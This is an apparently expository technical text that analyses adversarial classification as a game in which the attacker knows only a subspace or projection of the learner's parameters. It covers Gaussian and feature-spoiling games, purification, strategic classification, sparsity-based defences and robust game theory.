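Φ(−(‖θ‖ − εu)/σ).

The table gives its value for ‖θ‖ = 2 and ε = σ = 1.

| What the adversary knows | Error | Increase caused by the attack, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 15.9% | 13.59 |
| V, with k = 1 | 8.0% | 5.73 |
| V, with k = 2 | 5.1% | 2.83 |
| V, with k = 3 | 4.1% | 1.87 |
| V, with k = 10 | 2.8% | 0.55 |
| V, with k = 100 | 2.3% | 0.05 |

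When k = 1, the adversary knows θ except for its sign, and not knowing the sign halves the error. All these figures assume that the adversary moves without seeing w and that the game is played only once, since repeated play can reveal θ.

The adversary randomises its shift δ to stop the learner from rotating w to counter it. If δ were always the same, the learner would set w along θ − δ, and with k = 2 the average error would fall from 5.1 to 4.1 per cent. With k = 1 the learner cannot rotate w within the subspace, so a fixed shift works equally well for the adversary. The error is then 15.9 per cent for one sign of θ and 0.1 per cent for the other, which still averages 8.0 per cent.

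Ignorance also limits what a very large budget can achieve. An adversary who knows θ can reduce the learner to chance once ε reaches ‖θ‖. An adversary who knows only V never can, as long as the learner keeps w along θ. Suppose that the shift lowers ⟨w, θ − δ⟩ by s for some θ. For the opposite parameter −θ, which is just as likely, it raises the corresponding quantity by s. The two errors add up to

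1 − [Φ((s + ‖θ‖)/σ) − Φ((s − ‖θ‖)/σ)],

which is less than 1 for every s, so their average is less than 1/2.

### Why the adversary's gain shrinks as 1/k

In the table, the increase in the error is roughly proportional to 1/k. A Taylor expansion explains this. Write m = ‖θ‖/σ and let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution. For small values of ε/σ,

Φ(−m + εu/σ) ≈ Φ(−m) + φ(m)(εu/σ) + ½mφ(m)(εu/σ)².

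The mean of u is zero, because the shift is as likely to help the learner as to harm it, so the middle term disappears on average. The mean of u² is 1/k, because the squares of the k coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and all have the same mean. This leaves

error ≈ Φ(−m) + mφ(m)(ε/σ)²/(2k).

With the numbers in the table, the second term is 5.4/k percentage points. The approximation gives 5.40 points for k = 1 and 0.54 for k = 10, compared with exact increases of 5.73 and 0.55.

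The adversary's gain shrinks at a rate of about 1/k because the adversary cannot tell which of two opposite shifts is harmful. The harm from one and the help from the other cancel except for a small difference that depends on the square of u, whose typical size is about 1/√k. If the adversary could identify the harmful shift, its gain would shrink at the slower rate of about 1/√k.

When k is large, u is approximately normal with variance 1/k, and the error is close to

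Φ(−‖θ‖/√(σ² + ε²/k)).

The attack then does no more damage than extra noise in the data with variance ε²/k. To keep the damage constant as k grows, the adversary has to increase its budget in proportion to √k. An adversary who knows θ causes a 15.9 per cent error with a budget of 1. One who knows only the subspace would need a budget of about 17 to cause the same error when k = 100.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found a similar square root for attacks on single inputs. They compared the smallest change in any direction that alters a classifier's answer with the smallest such change along a randomly chosen line. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, the second is larger by a factor of √d, up to constants and with high probability. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers with slightly curved decision boundaries, and their estimates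 closely matched the behaviour of deep networks. But they used the shorter of the two distances to the boundary along the line, so helpful and harmful shifts do not cancel in their setting, and their theorem does not imply the 1/k result.

### The feature game with hidden features

We can extend the feature game to n features by adding n − 2 useless ones to the original two, whose accuracies are 0.9 and 0.8. The learner knows which feature is which. The adversary knows that the two informative features are among the n and considers all n(n − 1) placements of them equally likely. The n features span the subspace V.

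The learner now always relies on the stronger feature. The adversary spoils each feature with probability 1/n, so it hits the stronger one with probability 1/n and the learner's accuracy is

0.9 − 0.4/n.

Using the stronger feature gives the learner an accuracy of 0.70 for n = 2 and 0.86 for n = 10. When the adversary knows both features' identities, the learner's accuracy is 0.671. If the learner switched to the weaker feature, its accuracy would be 0.8 − 0.3/n, which is lower whenever n is at least 2. The adversary cannot do better because the stronger feature is equally likely to be any of the n.

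In the most informative case, n = 2, the adversary knows that both features matter, and the only thing it doesn't know is which is stronger. The learner can therefore use its better feature every time. When the adversary knew which feature was stronger, the learner used the better one only three times in seven, to avoid being predictable.

In both games, the adversary's gain shrinks in proportion to one over the dimension, but for different reasons. A wrong guess in the Gaussian game moves the clouds apart and helps the learner, whereas a wrong guess in the feature game wastes the attack, and the adversary guesses right with probability 1/n. The budget it needs to make up for its ignorance therefore differs too. To keep the damage constant, its budget only has to grow as √k in the Gaussian game, but in the feature game, an adversary that could spoil several features at once would have to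 spoil a fixed share of all n.

### Private information in place of a coin

The learner no longer randomises in the feature game, but it remains unpredictable because, to the adversary, each of the n features is equally likely to be in use, as if the learner had picked one at random. Game theorists call this purification, the replacement of a mixed strategy by a pure one that depends on private information.

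Harsanyi gave the best-known result of this kind in 1973. He added small random fluctuations to the payoffs and let each player see only the fluctuations in their own. Each player then almost always has a single best choice, which opponents cannot predict. In almost all games, as the fluctuations shrink to zero, the frequencies of the choices approach the probabilities in the original mixed equilibrium.

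For example, suppose that in the feature game with full knowledge, the learner's payoff from using the stronger feature changes by a private amount, drawn uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, and the adversary's payoff from spoiling that feature changes by another such amount. In equilibrium, the learner uses the stronger feature whenever its private amount is above about 0.0014. This happens 43.1 per cent of the time, close to the 3/7, or 42.9 per cent, that the learner would otherwise need a randomising device to produce.

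Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, argue that this account leaves out the older idea of mixing as deliberate concealment. In their version, a player's type is the probability it assigns to the opponent finding out its mixed strategy. An equilibrium mixture then combines deliberate randomising with the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use. They show that some deliberate randomising remains whenever the best replies form a cycle. The feature game with full knowledge has such a cycle, so a learner who fears that the adversary will find out its mixed strategy would still want to randomise deliberately.

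Other theorems do not need fluctuating payoffs but require private information to be atomless, meaning that no single value has positive probability. In *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) showed that when a statistician observes data and chooses among finitely many decisions, every randomised rule has an equivalent non-randomised rule if the data have finitely many possible distributions, all atomless. They also restated the result for games. *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* extends the idea to games with finitely many players and moves. Such a game has a pure equilibrium if each player's private observation is atomless and independent of everyone else's observations and payoffs. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* shows that under weaker conditions, a pure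 strategy can replace a mixed one with little effect on anyone's expected payoff.

None of these theorems covers the two solutions above. In the feature game, the learner's type has finitely many values, so it is not atomless. In the Gaussian game, the type is atomless when k is at least 2, but the adversary has infinitely many shifts, and Dvoretzky and colleagues showed by counterexample that their result can fail for infinitely many distributions. θ also affects the adversary's payoff, which violates the independence condition. The learner does not need to randomize in the feature game because the prior is symmetric.

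### An uneven prior

Take the feature game with n = 2, and suppose that the adversary thinks feature A is the stronger one with probability 0.8 and feature B with probability 0.2. If the learner still always used the stronger feature, the adversary would spoil A every time. The learner's average accuracy would be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

The learner can do better by randomizing. In equilibrium, if A is the stronger feature, the learner uses A with probability 4/7 and B otherwise. If B is stronger, the learner always uses B. The adversary spoils A with probability 4/7. The learner's accuracy averages 0.683 whichever feature the adversary spoils, so the adversary has no better attack. The learner has no better rule either, because when the adversary spoils A with probability 4/7, A and B are equally good choices if A is stronger, and B is the better choice if B is stronger.

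Only the type the adversary expects has to randomize. When B is the stronger feature, the prior misleads the adversary, and the learner can fully exploit the adversary's mistake.

With two features, the learner must mix if the prior is even slightly imbalanced. Let q be the probability that A is stronger, with q above 1/2. When A is stronger, the learner uses it with probability (4 − q)/(7q). This equals 1 at q = 1/2 and falls to 3/7 at q = 1, where the adversary knows everything.

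A learner loses little accuracy by ignoring a small imbalance, though. With n features, let q be the highest probability that the adversary assigns to any one of them being the stronger. A learner who always uses the stronger feature is guaranteed an average accuracy of 0.9 − 0.4q. No rule can guarantee more than 0.9 − 0.4/n, because the adversary can always spoil a feature at random. The learner therefore loses at most 0.4(q − 1/n) by not mixing. If n = 10 and q = 0.11, the loss is at most 0.004.

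The learner could also avoid tossing a coin in the example with q = 0.8 if it had more private information. Suppose the stronger feature's accuracy varied slightly around 0.9 and only the learner knew the exact figure. When A was the stronger feature, the learner could use it if the figure fell in roughly the top four-sevenths of its range and use B otherwise. The adversary would face the same uncertainty as before. The learner needs its choice to be unpredictable, and randomising is one way to achieve that.

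In the Gaussian game, an uneven prior changes the learner's best direction but need not force it to randomise. Suppose θ is either (2, 0) or (0, 2), with equal probability, and ε = σ = 1. If the learner sets w along θ, the adversary's best shift has length 1 and points halfway between the two possibilities, giving an error of 9.8 per cent. Setting w along θ is no longer optimal, because the learner could cut the error against that shift to 7.0 per cent by tilting w away from the shift.

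Still, whenever ‖θ‖ is at least 2ε, the learner has a deterministic optimal rule, whatever the prior. Against any distribution of shifts, the learner's best directions are close enough to θ that ⟨w, θ − δ⟩ is positive for every shift available to the adversary. Where this inner product is positive, the error is a convex function of w. A learner mixing over several such directions could therefore average them and rescale the result to length 1, and this single w would do at least as well against every shift.

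An uneven prior does help the adversary. If k = 1 and θ has a particular sign with probability 0.9, the adversary always pushes against that sign. The average error is then 14.3 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent under an even prior and 15.9 per cent when the adversary knows θ. The dimension of V alone is therefore a poor measure of how much the adversary knows, and the 1/k result requires a prior that treats all directions in V alike. The length of θ matters less. If the adversary doesn't know the length either, but it is always above ε, the learner still sets w along θ and the adversary still picks a random direction. The error is then an average over the possible lengths.

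### When the learner does not know θ either

These results also depend on the learner knowing θ. If the learner knows only V and the uniform prior, any w in V is as likely to point away from θ as toward it, and the error is 50 per cent even without an attack.

A learner normally has to estimate θ from data. If the estimate is off by an angle a, the signal ⟨w, θ⟩ falls from ‖θ‖ to ‖θ‖ cos a. With k = 10 and an estimate 60 degrees off, roughly what a single labelled example would give, the error is 17.0 per cent. This is higher than the error when the learner and the adversary both know θ, so the adversary's ignorance does not make up for an estimate this poor.

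In the feature game, a learner that knows less may need to randomize again. When n = 2 and neither player knows which feature is stronger, the learner has no private information, and the adversary would spoil any feature it always used. The learner therefore has to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives an accuracy of 0.675. When n = 3, the learner doesn't need to randomize even if it knows only which two features are informative. It can use feature 1 when the pair is 1 and 2, feature 2 when the pair is 2 and 3, and feature 3 when the pair is 1 and 3. It then uses each feature a third of the time, and the adversary cannot tell which one to spoil.

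In published classification games, the attacker often has the private information instead of the learner. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) studies a game in which the attacker knows its own type and the defender must choose a classifier knowing only a prior over the possible types. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study a defender who does not know whether it faces an attacker or an ordinary user. They find that the defender must randomise, and that it should mix only among classifiers that apply a threshold to the attacker's reward. The attacker also randomises, roughly imitating ordinary users among the attacks with the highest rewards. It knows that it is an attacker, but this secret, like that of the learner facing an uneven prior, is too coarse to make its choices unpredictable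 by itself.

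## When the adversary sees only part of the parameter vector

An adversary who knows only that θ lies in V cannot tell a harmful shift from its opposite. Knowing the projection of θ onto V lets it tell the two apart, so in the Gaussian game it usually has no reason to randomise. Its attack is then stronger, but the learner can predict it and prepare.

### The learner's tilt

Let θ = a + b, where a is the projection of θ onto V and b is orthogonal to V. The adversary knows a and the length s of b, but considers every direction for b in the m-dimensional space orthogonal to V equally likely. The learner knows θ and V, so it knows which part of θ the adversary can't see. Assume that ε is below ‖a‖ and that, as before, the adversary moves without seeing w. The solution and the numbers for this game come directly from the definitions, not from a published paper.

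If the budget is small or m is large, the adversary spends everything along a, so δ = εa/‖a‖. The learner can predict this shift, and its best reply is to point w along the shifted mean:

w ∝ θ − εa/‖a‖ = (1 − ε/‖a‖)a + b.

Compared with a learner who sets w along θ, this one puts less weight on the part of θ that the adversary knows and more on the hidden part. It tilts towards b. The shifted means lie at a distance √((‖a‖ − ε)² + s²) from the origin, so the error is

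Φ(−√((‖a‖ − ε)² + s²)/σ).

If ‖a‖ = 1.6 and s = 1.2, then ‖θ‖ = 2, as in the earlier examples. With ε = σ = 1 and m = 10, θ is at 37 degrees to a, the learner's w is at 63 degrees, and the error is 0.090. A learner who kept w along θ would have an error of 0.115 against the same attack, and a fully informed adversary would cause an error of 0.159. The adversary's ignorance therefore lowers the error by 4.4 percentage points even if the learner keeps w along θ, and tilting w away from a lowers it by another 2.5.

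The table varies how much of θ the adversary knows, keeping ‖θ‖ = 2 and m = 10.

| Length of the known part, ‖a‖ | Error with the tilt | Error without the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 1.6 | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| 1.8 | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| 2.0 (all of θ) | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If the adversary does not attack, tilting raises the learner's error in the example from 2.3 to 3.7 per cent. An adversary who knows more than the learner thinks can also exploit the tilt.

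Knowing a projection helps the adversary far more than knowing a subspace. An adversary who knew only a ten-dimensional V could raise the error to just 2.8 per cent, and its gain for small budgets was proportional to ε². An adversary who knows the projection a always pushes in the right direction along it, so its gain for small budgets is proportional to ε and is about ‖a‖/‖θ‖ of a fully informed adversary's gain.

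The same fraction appeared earlier for a confined adversary, who knows θ but can shift the data only within V. The two games have the same solution here, so not knowing b limits the adversary exactly as much as being confined to V. The confined adversary's closest available shift to θ is also εa/‖a‖, so the learner chooses the same w and has the same error of 9.0 per cent.

### When the adversary gambles on the hidden part

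The two games stop agreeing if the adversary gains by pushing outside V, in a direction it has to guess. Suppose it turns its shift by an angle t away from a, towards a random unit vector v in the hidden space. Let R = √((‖a‖ − ε)² + s²), and let u be the inner product of v with the direction of b. The mean of u is zero and the mean of u² is 1/m. Given the learner's tilted w,

⟨w, δ⟩ = (ε/R)[(‖a‖ − ε) cos t + su sin t].

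For small t, the turn therefore changes ⟨w, θ − δ⟩ by about

(ε/R)[(‖a‖ − ε)t²/2 − sut].

The first term is the force that the adversary gives up along a. It lowers the error by φ(R/σ)ε(‖a‖ − ε)t²/(2σR). The second term is the gamble. It averages to zero, so only its second-order effect matters. The second derivative of Φ(−z) is zφ(z), so the gamble raises the average error by φ(R/σ)ε²s²t²/(2σ³Rm). Comparing the two effects shows that, to second order, a small turn does not pay if

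s²/(mσ²) ≤ (‖a‖ − ε)/ε.

The left side of the condition is the strength of the hidden signal per dimension, relative to the noise. The right side is the known signal that remains after the attack, relative to the budget. In the example, the two sides are 0.144 and 0.6, so the condition holds. With the other numbers fixed, it holds for any budget up to about 1.40.

This rules out only small turns, so larger ones need a numerical check. With m = 10, turning the shift by 30, 60 and 90 degrees gives errors of 8.3, 6.4 and 4.3 per cent, all below the 9.0 per cent from pushing straight along a. Using only part of the budget does not help the adversary either, because the learner still puts some weight on a, so any extra push along a increases the error. With m = 3, pushing along a is still best. With m = 2 the condition fails, but the adversary gains very little, since a turn of about 30 degrees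 raises the error only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent.

The adversary gains more when m = 1 and it doesn't know only the sign of b. In equilibrium, it turns its shift about 32 degrees away from a and tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two possible values of b to push towards. The hidden part is no longer safe, so the learner tilts w less, to about 50 degrees from a instead of 63. The error is 9.7 per cent. An adversary who knows a can guarantee an error of 9.0 per cent for any m by pushing along a, so a larger hidden space removes only the extra 0.7 points.

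The shift εa/‖a‖ is the same for every s, so the adversary does not need to know s if this shift is optimal for each length it considers possible.

### Applicants who see part of a scoring rule

Bechavod and colleagues also found that a decision-maker should adjust its weights when the people responding to it know only a projection of those weights. But the decision-maker in their model, a bank, adjusts its weights in the opposite direction, towards what people can see.

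In their model, an applicant with features x has true quality ⟨w\*, x⟩, where w\* is a vector that the bank knows. The bank scores applicants with a rule w of length at most 1, which may differ from w\*. Members of group g know only Π_g w, the projection of w onto their group's subspace. They choose new features x′ to maximise

⟨Π_g w, x′⟩ − ½(x′ − x)ᵀA_g(x′ − x),

where the matrix A_g gives the cost of changing features. Their best response is to move by A_g⁻¹Π_g w. If all changes are equally costly, they move along the projection, just as the adversary pushes along a.

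The bank moves first, anticipates this response and tries to maximise the total improvement in true quality across two groups. Its best rule is proportional to (Π₁A₁⁻¹ + Π₂A₂⁻¹)w\*. Bechavod and colleagues give an example with w\* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and equal costs, where one group sees the first and third features and the other sees the second and third. If the bank uses w\* itself as the rule, total quality rises by 10/9, or about 1.11. If it weights the three features equally, quality rises by 2/√3, or about 1.15, which is the maximum according to the formula. Equal weighting does better because both groups can see and respond to the third feature, even though it matters least to quality.

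The bank adds weight to the part of its rule that people can see because it wants them to respond, while the Gaussian learner removes weight from the part of θ that the adversary can see because the adversary uses what it sees to attack.

The rule that is best overall can make one group worse off. In another of the paper's examples, only the second feature counts towards quality, and one group can see only the first. For members of this group, the two features rise and fall together. The bank gives the first feature a negative weight because that improves the other group most. The first group responds by lowering that feature, and its quality falls. By a calculation from the example's matrices, the other group gains about 13 times as much as this one loses.

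Differences in knowledge alone cannot cause such a loss. Bechavod and colleagues proved that neither group loses if the two cost matrices are proportional or if the groups' subspaces are orthogonal. One group may still gain much more than the other. When all costs equal 1, the difference between their gains is at most ‖Π₁w\* − Π₂w\*‖, the distance between the parts of w\* that the two groups can see.

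They checked this bound on the Adult dataset and a dataset of credit-card clients in Taiwan. They split people into groups by age, education, marital status or country, and took the five main directions of variation in each group's features as its subspace. The bound always held but was sometimes loose. When they split the credit-card clients by education, the difference in gains was 0.05 and the bound was 0.52. When they split the Adult data by country, the figures were 0.66 and 0.89. They computed the applicants' responses from the model, so these experiments do not test whether real applicants infer a projection.

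Bechavod and colleagues assume that applicants avoid hidden directions, whereas Avasarala and colleagues derive the same behaviour from a prior. In part of their analysis, members of group g start from a normal distribution over rules, centred on Π_g w with variance γ² in every direction. They then see the true rule with added noise of variance τ². They respond best by moving by A_g⁻¹ times a weighted average of Π_g w and the noisy signal, with weight γ²/(γ² + τ²) on the signal. They therefore move almost as Bechavod and colleagues assume when τ² is much larger than γ², and almost as if they knew the whole rule when τ² is much smaller.

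These applicants never move in a hidden direction, however strong the hidden part of the rule is. An applicant's score is linear in the features, so moving in an unknown direction has zero expected gain and a sure penalty. In the Gaussian game, the adversary's payoff is curved, which gives such a move a small positive expected gain, so the condition on s²/(mσ²) is needed there.

Avasarala and colleagues also examined how much a group gains from lower costs of changing its features. Suppose that each group's cost of changes inside its subspace is separate from its cost of changes outside it. Then the group with lower costs is guaranteed at least as large an average gain in score as the other group, whatever the rule and the noise, only if it sees every direction that the other group sees, so better information can make up for higher costs.

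### Classifiers that people have to guess

The bank can choose its best rule because it knows what each group sees. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) studies a firm without this knowledge. The firm keeps its classifier f secret. Users see some past cases with the firm's decisions, fit their own estimate f̂ and adapt their features to it. The firm has trained f to withstand users who know f exactly. The paper's "price of opacity" is the firm's error when users respond to f̂ minus its error when they respond to f.

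This price can be negative, but Ghalme and colleagues gave a condition that makes it positive. Some users receive a different decision depending on whether they respond to f or to f̂. If their share of the population is more than twice the firm's error under full transparency, secrecy makes the firm less accurate. With two labels, exactly one of the two decisions about each of these users is correct. Secrecy corrects a decision only where transparency would have produced an error, so the corrections cannot exceed the transparent error rate. The other changed decisions are new mistakes, and under this condition they outnumber the corrections.

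Small errors in f̂ can change many decisions. In one of their experiments, users' scores follow a standard normal distribution, and users with scores above zero are qualified. Raising a score by one unit costs 1, and users will pay up to 2 to be accepted. A firm facing fully informed users should set the threshold at 2, which all qualified users and no others can reach. But a user who thinks the threshold is 1.99 stops there and is rejected. If every user made this mistake, the firm would wrongly reject everyone with an original score between 0 and 2, or 47.7 per cent of the population.

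In the experiment, the price of opacity was about 0.5 when users had seen very few cases. It levelled off at about 0.3 once they had seen around 100, even though f and f̂ by then agreed on almost everyone's original features. Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy reduced the firm's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when users had few examples and by about 4 points when they had 4,096.

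These results do not mean that an adversary's ignorance can hurt a learner who takes it into account. In the example above, the firm loses when qualified people try to adapt and fail, because it wants them to succeed. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's failures never hurt the learner. The firm also assumed that users knew f. Ghalme and colleagues showed that if the firm can predict how users will respond to any classifier, it can again learn a nearly optimal one from data. The Gaussian learner can likewise predict the attack, because it knows a. If it misjudged which part of θ the adversary knew, it would tilt the wrong way.

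A learner can also decide how much users know. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), users share a prior over possible classifiers, and the learner announces a set that must contain the one it uses. Users rule out classifiers outside the set, then weigh their chance of acceptance against the cost of changing their features. For a linear classifier, such an announcement can convey either of the two kinds of subspace knowledge. If a lender publishes the weights on some features, users learn the projection of its weight vector onto those coordinates. If the lender says that it ignores certain features, users learn a subspace that contains the weight vector, but not where in that subspace it lies.

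Cohen and colleagues show how incomplete knowledge can separate qualified from unqualified people. Initial scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and people who start at 1.9 or higher are qualified. A person gains 1 by passing and loses an amount equal to any increase in their score. If everyone knows the threshold, the learner does best by setting it at 2, but anyone who starts above 1 still gains by raising their score to 2. The 45 per cent of people who start between 1 and 1.9 therefore pass when they should fail, so accuracy is only 0.55.

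Now suppose people believe the threshold is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Moving from 1.8 to 2 loses them 0.2 in utility and raises their chance of passing by only 0.1, so people who start below 1.8 go no further than 1.8. Those between 1.8 and 1.9 stay where they are for the same reason. People above 1.9 move to 2 because they lose less than 0.1 by doing so. The learner uses the threshold of 2 and classifies everyone correctly.

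In this example the learner announces both thresholds. People never considered any others, so this is the same as announcing nothing, and the example shows that the learner can do better with secrecy than with full disclosure. Partial disclosure is harder to analyze. Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best announcement is NP-hard for an arbitrary prior, even when a single score describes each person, but they solved the case of a uniform prior.

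A user's best response can also be hard to compute. With n possible classifiers, the number of steps needed can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ, even with only two features. For linear classifiers with d features, on the order of nᵈ steps are enough. The adversary in the Gaussian game doesn't have this difficulty as long as its best shift is along a.

### Attackers who know the classifier but not the projection

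In the cases so far, people knew a projection of the parameters but not the rest. When a sparsifying front end protects a classifier, the attacker may instead know all of the classifier's weights but not the projection. The front end is a filter that rewrites each input in a fixed basis, such as wavelets, keeps the K largest of its N coefficients and sets the others to zero. Most images have only a few large coefficients, so the filter preserves the picture while removing much of an attacker's small change.

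*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) analyses an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε. Without a front end, the best attack changes every pixel by ε, with the sign of the corresponding weight in w. This moves the classifier's output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

A front end passes to the classifier only the part of the change e that lies in the span of the K retained basis vectors. Let P be the projection onto this span. The output moves by ⟨w, Pe⟩ = ⟨Pw, e⟩, so the effect of e depends on w only through Pw. An attacker who knows the front end therefore chooses e using the signs of Pw. An attacker who knows only w uses the signs of w, and the front end removes part of the resulting change.

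Marzi and colleagues proved that for random weights, the front end reduces the effect of the less informed attack to about K/N of its original size. If each basis vector is concentrated on a small part of the image, the better informed attack may do more damage by at most a factor that depends on a power of log N. Both results assume the attack is too weak to change which coefficients the filter keeps.

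A direct calculation shows that knowing the projection would help the attacker more if the budget limited the Euclidean length of the change, as in the Gaussian game. For random weights, the informed attack would keep about √(K/N) of its original effect and the uninformed one about K/N. If the filter keeps 2 per cent of the coefficients, these fractions are about 14 and 2 per cent.

In tests on handwritten 3s and 7s, Marzi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 97.3 per cent against attackers who knew only w and 94.6 per cent against those who also knew the front end. Without the front end, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.2 per cent to zero. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) with a different wavelet and budget, and measured 98.4 and 95.4 per cent. In both studies, attackers who knew the front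 end reduced accuracy by about three percentage points more than those who knew only w.

The extra knowledge did not always help. When the budget was large or the filter kept many coefficients, the attack changed which coefficients survived. The better informed attacker had targeted the original image's subspace, which no longer applied, and did less damage than an attacker who ignored the front end. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues fixed this by having the attacker recompute the projection after each change to the image.

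They also tested a small neural network on all ten digits. With the front end, accuracy was 78 per cent under their one-step attack, but 61 per cent under a repeated gradient attack that started from 100 random points and kept updating its estimate of the projection. Without the front end, accuracy under the repeated attack was only 5 per cent. These 2018 figures come from the researchers who designed the defence. A stronger attack could reduce the 61 per cent further, and the theorems for linear classifiers do not set a lower limit on the network's accuracy.

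## Robust solutions when the adversary has no prior

An adversary may know the set Θ of possible parameters but have no basis for calling some of them more likely than others. Harsanyi's method averages over a prior, so this adversary needs another way to compare attacks. It can maximise its guaranteed damage, minimise its regret, or guard against a family of priors. The calculations for the Gaussian and feature games in this section come directly from the definitions, not from a published paper.

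### Three ways to choose an attack

Let q be the adversary's probability distribution over attacks. Let e(q, θ) be the lowest error that a learner with parameter θ can achieve against q, e₀(θ) its error without an attack, and v(θ) the value of the game when both players know θ. The damage is the increase in error, D(q, θ) = e(q, θ) − e₀(θ).

An adversary who wants the largest guaranteed damage solves

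max over q of min over θ in Θ of D(q, θ).

Regret is the error that the adversary forgoes by not knowing θ. An adversary who wants to keep it small in the worst case solves

min over q of max over θ in Θ of [v(θ) − e(q, θ)].

An adversary who considers several priors reasonable, and collects them in a family P, can solve

max over q of min over π in P of the mean of D(q, θ) when θ is drawn from π.

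If P contains a single prior, this gives the same attack as Harsanyi's method. If P contains every prior on Θ, it is the same as maximising guaranteed damage.

The three can recommend very different attacks. Take a variant of the feature game in which only one of two features is informative. Either feature A has an accuracy of 0.9 and B is useless, or B has an accuracy of 0.6 and A is useless. Only the learner knows which. Spoiling A lowers the learner's accuracy by 40 percentage points in the first case, and spoiling B lowers it by 10 points in the second. Spoiling the useless feature has no effect. For the last row of the table, the adversary believes that the probability that A is informative is between 0.3 and 0.6.

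| Criterion | Probability of spoiling A | Damage if A is informative | Damage if B is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed damage | 0.2 | 8 points | 8 points |
| Worst-case regret | 0.8 | 32 points | 2 points |
| Family of priors | 1 | 40 points | 0 points |

The adversary who maximises its worst-case damage spends most of its effort on the feature where it can do little harm. The adversary who minimises regret reverses the proportions, because missing a chance to do 40 points of damage is worse than missing a chance to do 10. The third adversary always attacks A, because A is the better target under every prior in the family.

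### The Gaussian game without a prior

Suppose the adversary knows V and ‖θ‖, with ‖θ‖ above ε, but has no prior over directions. Its best attack is still the random full-budget shift that was optimal under the uniform prior. This attack treats all directions in V alike, so the error is the same for every θ in V of the given length. With ‖θ‖ = 2, ε = σ = 1 and k = 2, the error is 5.1 per cent.

No other attack guarantees a higher error. If the learner sets w along θ, the error averaged over all directions of θ is at most 5.1 per cent, whatever the adversary does, so every attack causes an error of 5.1 per cent or less for at least one θ. The error that the adversary can guarantee without a prior therefore equals the value of the game under the uniform prior.

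The other two criteria lead to the same attack. Both e₀(θ) and v(θ) depend only on the length of θ, so the attack with the highest guaranteed error also has the lowest worst-case regret. The attack is also the same for a family of priors, as long as the family includes the uniform prior.

The learner has no matching guarantee, though. For any particular θ, the adversary may happen to push in the right direction, and the error is then 15.9 per cent, the same as if the adversary had known θ. The learner can count on an error of 5.1 per cent only if it assumes the adversary picks a direction at random. Under the uniform prior, the two guarantees coincide because both are averages over θ.

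The equality also depends on the adversary knowing ‖θ‖. A linear subspace contains vectors of every length, so an adversary who knows only V cannot rule out a θ so long that a shift of length ε makes no noticeable difference. The table gives the damage and regret of the uniform attack for three values of ‖θ‖, again with k = 2 and ε = σ = 1.

| ‖θ‖ | Damage, in percentage points | Regret, in percentage points |
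|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 10.76 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

If the adversary knows only that the length of θ is between 2 and 4, it can guarantee just 0.03 points of damage, because the damage is smallest when θ is longest. With a prior over lengths, the figure would be an average over the column, which is higher. If the length has no upper limit, no attack guarantees any damage, and the uniform attack scores the same as doing nothing under this criterion.

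Worst-case regret can still distinguish between attacks, because the shortest θ determines it. If the adversary knows only that ‖θ‖ is at least 2, its worst-case regret is 10.8 points with the uniform attack and 13.6 points with no attack. No attack has a lower worst-case regret than the uniform one, since at each length of θ no attack does better on average over the directions. An adversary who knows V and little else should therefore choose an attack by its worst-case regret rather than its guaranteed damage.

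### Robust games

In *Robust Game Theory* (2006), Aghassi and Bertsimas developed a general theory of games in which every player prepares for the worst case. The players know a bounded set U of possible payoff functions but assign no probabilities to them. Given the other players' strategies x₋ᵢ, player i chooses a mixed strategy xᵢ that solves

max over xᵢ of min over u in U of uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

The strategies form a robust-optimization equilibrium if each player's choice solves this problem given the choices of the others. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that every finite game with a bounded set U has such an equilibrium. For each u, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so its worst-case payoff is a minimum of linear functions and is therefore concave. The player's best replies then form a convex set, and the usual fixed-point argument for Nash equilibria applies.

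The concept is weaker than ex post equilibrium, which requires each strategy to be a best reply whatever the true payoffs are. The Gaussian game has no ex post equilibrium, since a different shift is best for each θ. If ‖θ‖ is known, it does have a robust equilibrium, in which the learner sets w along θ and the adversary shifts the data in a random direction.

Robust players need only agree on which values of θ are possible, rather than share a prior as Harsanyi's players must. The learner can still work out the attack only if it knows the adversary's set Θ and criterion. The game is also no longer zero-sum. Under a shared prior, both players care about the same average error, but in the robust version the adversary judges an attack by the least favourable θ, while the learner judges a classifier by the true θ. These can differ, so the minimax theorem no longer ensures that the two players'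 guarantees are equal.

The finite-game theorem does not cover the Gaussian game, which has infinitely many shifts and directions. In *Robust games*, Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017) extended the theory to a broader class of payoff functions. They also related robust equilibria to approximate Nash equilibria of the game without uncertainty. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a given amount by changing strategy alone. When they applied the theory to two firms competing on output, the results with and without uncertainty differed significantly.

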